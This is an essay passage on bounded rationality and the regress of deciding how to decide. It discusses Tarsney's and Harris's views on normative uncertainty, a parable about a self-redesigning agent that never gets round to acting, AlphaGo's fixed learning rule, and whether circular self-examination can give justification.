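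Tarsney objects to one way out, which is to say that people are rational if they do what they are certain is rational. Someone who became certain for no good reason that an act was permissible would then automatically be right, and no new evidence or argument could count against them. The agent that rates computing at 0 and never tests the rating has a similar problem, except that its rating is false.

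Tarsney's solution is to make a single norm external, so that it applies even to people who reject it. In its simplest version, the norm requires people to choose the option they have most reason to choose on average across the moral views they consider possible, with each view weighted by their credence in it. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, agrees that we must accept some norm but thinks the right level for it varies with the situation.

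Harris also argues that all decisions are forced, because at any moment a person must either decide now or continue to deliberate. If a pan of oil catches fire, someone who looks for the right way to decide what to do has chosen to let it burn longer. Harris calls the solution "when forced, do your best". This explains why an agent without a justified rule for stopping isn't stuck, since it can't avoid choosing. But doing its best doesn't ensure a good outcome. In Harris's own version of the fire, a man has good evidence for the false belief that water will put it out. Given what he believes, he ought to throw water on it, although this will make the fire fiercer.

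According to Tarsney, Lin also accepts an external norm and connects it with adaptive rationality, the general idea that a way of deciding is rational if it suits the environment in which the agent uses it. The habit of always gambling suits an environment where the sure payment is 17 in one bet out of ten. If the payment were 17 in eight bets out of ten, an agent that compared first would average 15.6, while one that always gambled would still average 15. Two agents could therefore have the same habit and have examined it equally little, but only the one in the first environment would be rational to leave it unexamined.

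Such answers explain how stopping can be rational, but they don't help an agent find out whether its own stopping is rational. To learn which environment it is in, the agent would have to do some of the thinking it skipped.

### The agent that never gets round to acting

The same problem arises in agent foundations for agents that can redesign themselves. In one parable, an agent spends much of its resources on a single calculation, so it uses some of them to look for a faster method. It finds one almost immediately, and all its later decisions improve. It then builds a procedure for deciding when to look for better methods, improves that procedure, and then improves how it makes such improvements. Several levels later, when it has hardly moved for a very long time, a fast, stupid predator eats it.

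The agent can always push its boundary outwards by evaluating something it has so far taken for granted. A company can review its projects and how it conducts those reviews, but eventually it reaches a way of reviewing that it uses without having reviewed it. The agent has scrutinized whatever lies on the new boundary less than anything inside it. Its picture of its own procedures also gets cruder at each level, because each level has more to describe and all levels share the same limited resources. The parable leaves open whether an agent could know how well it uses its resources as a whole, in a form small enough to fit in its memory.

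One reply is that a search for a better method can save more computation than it uses. Suppose the old method takes a billion steps per decision, the new one takes a million, and finding the new one took ten billion. After eleven decisions, the agent has saved more steps than the search took. In hindsight, the agent can judge whether the search was worthwhile by comparing these numbers, without appealing to the boundary. Beforehand, it has to estimate what the search will bring using a procedure it hasn't evaluated, as does the designer looking for a bounded-optimal program.

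Engineers who tune machine-learning programs usually stop after a level or two. If each level of tuning tries ten versions of the level below, three levels take a thousand runs, and each level tends to improve the results less than the one before. Engineers expect the improvements to shrink only because they have seen it happen so often. Critics point out that an agent can sometimes do better than rely on experience. If it knows how many steps it has left, it may be able to prove, much as a Gödel machine would, that switching to a faster proof checker would be worthwhile.

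Another reply divides the boundary into a ceiling and a floor. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, uses a neural network to judge moves quickly, and a fixed rule adjusts the network as the program learns. The rule is part of the ceiling because nothing in the program revises it. The network's quick judgements are the floor. The program can't examine each judgement as it happens, but it can adjust the network based on the consequences. A small change to the floor can affect everything that relies on it, while a change to the ceiling doesn't immediately affect the floor.

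Some critics object that the floor isn't part of the boundary, since the program evaluates and improves it. But an agent that tried to justify its quick judgements one by one would fall further and further behind. If a judgement takes a second and checking it takes a minute, an hour of judgements needs sixty hours of checking. To keep up, the agent would need a theory of when its quick judgements are reliable, and the theory would have to be simple enough to apply in about a second.

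An agent might instead use a single procedure for every decision, including how to improve the procedure. Anything it learned about making decisions would then also help it decide how to decide. The objection is that such a procedure would have many parts, and running them would involve constant small choices. If each of these choices required running the whole procedure, it would never finish. Kosoy's regret bounds avoid this difficulty because the designers, rather than the agent, justify the fixed core.

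Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that people can only examine their present judgement by using it. He doesn't think he should simply trust his brain, because it makes mistakes. But he has nothing better to inspect it with, so he asks how well it works in practice, and on which sorts of problems. On this view, an agent can question any part of its thinking as long as it relies on other parts to do so, rather than examining a fixed number of levels and treating everything above them as arbitrary.

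This is circular, and philosophers disagree about whether circular reasoning can justify anything. Foundationalists hold that a chain of reasons must end in beliefs that need no support. Coherentists hold that a belief is justified if it belongs to a set of beliefs that fit together. Coherence alone doesn't help the agent that rates computing at 0, since that rating fits all its experience. But if the agent remembers that several of its other low ratings proved wrong when it tested them, it has a reason, by its own present judgement, to test this one too.
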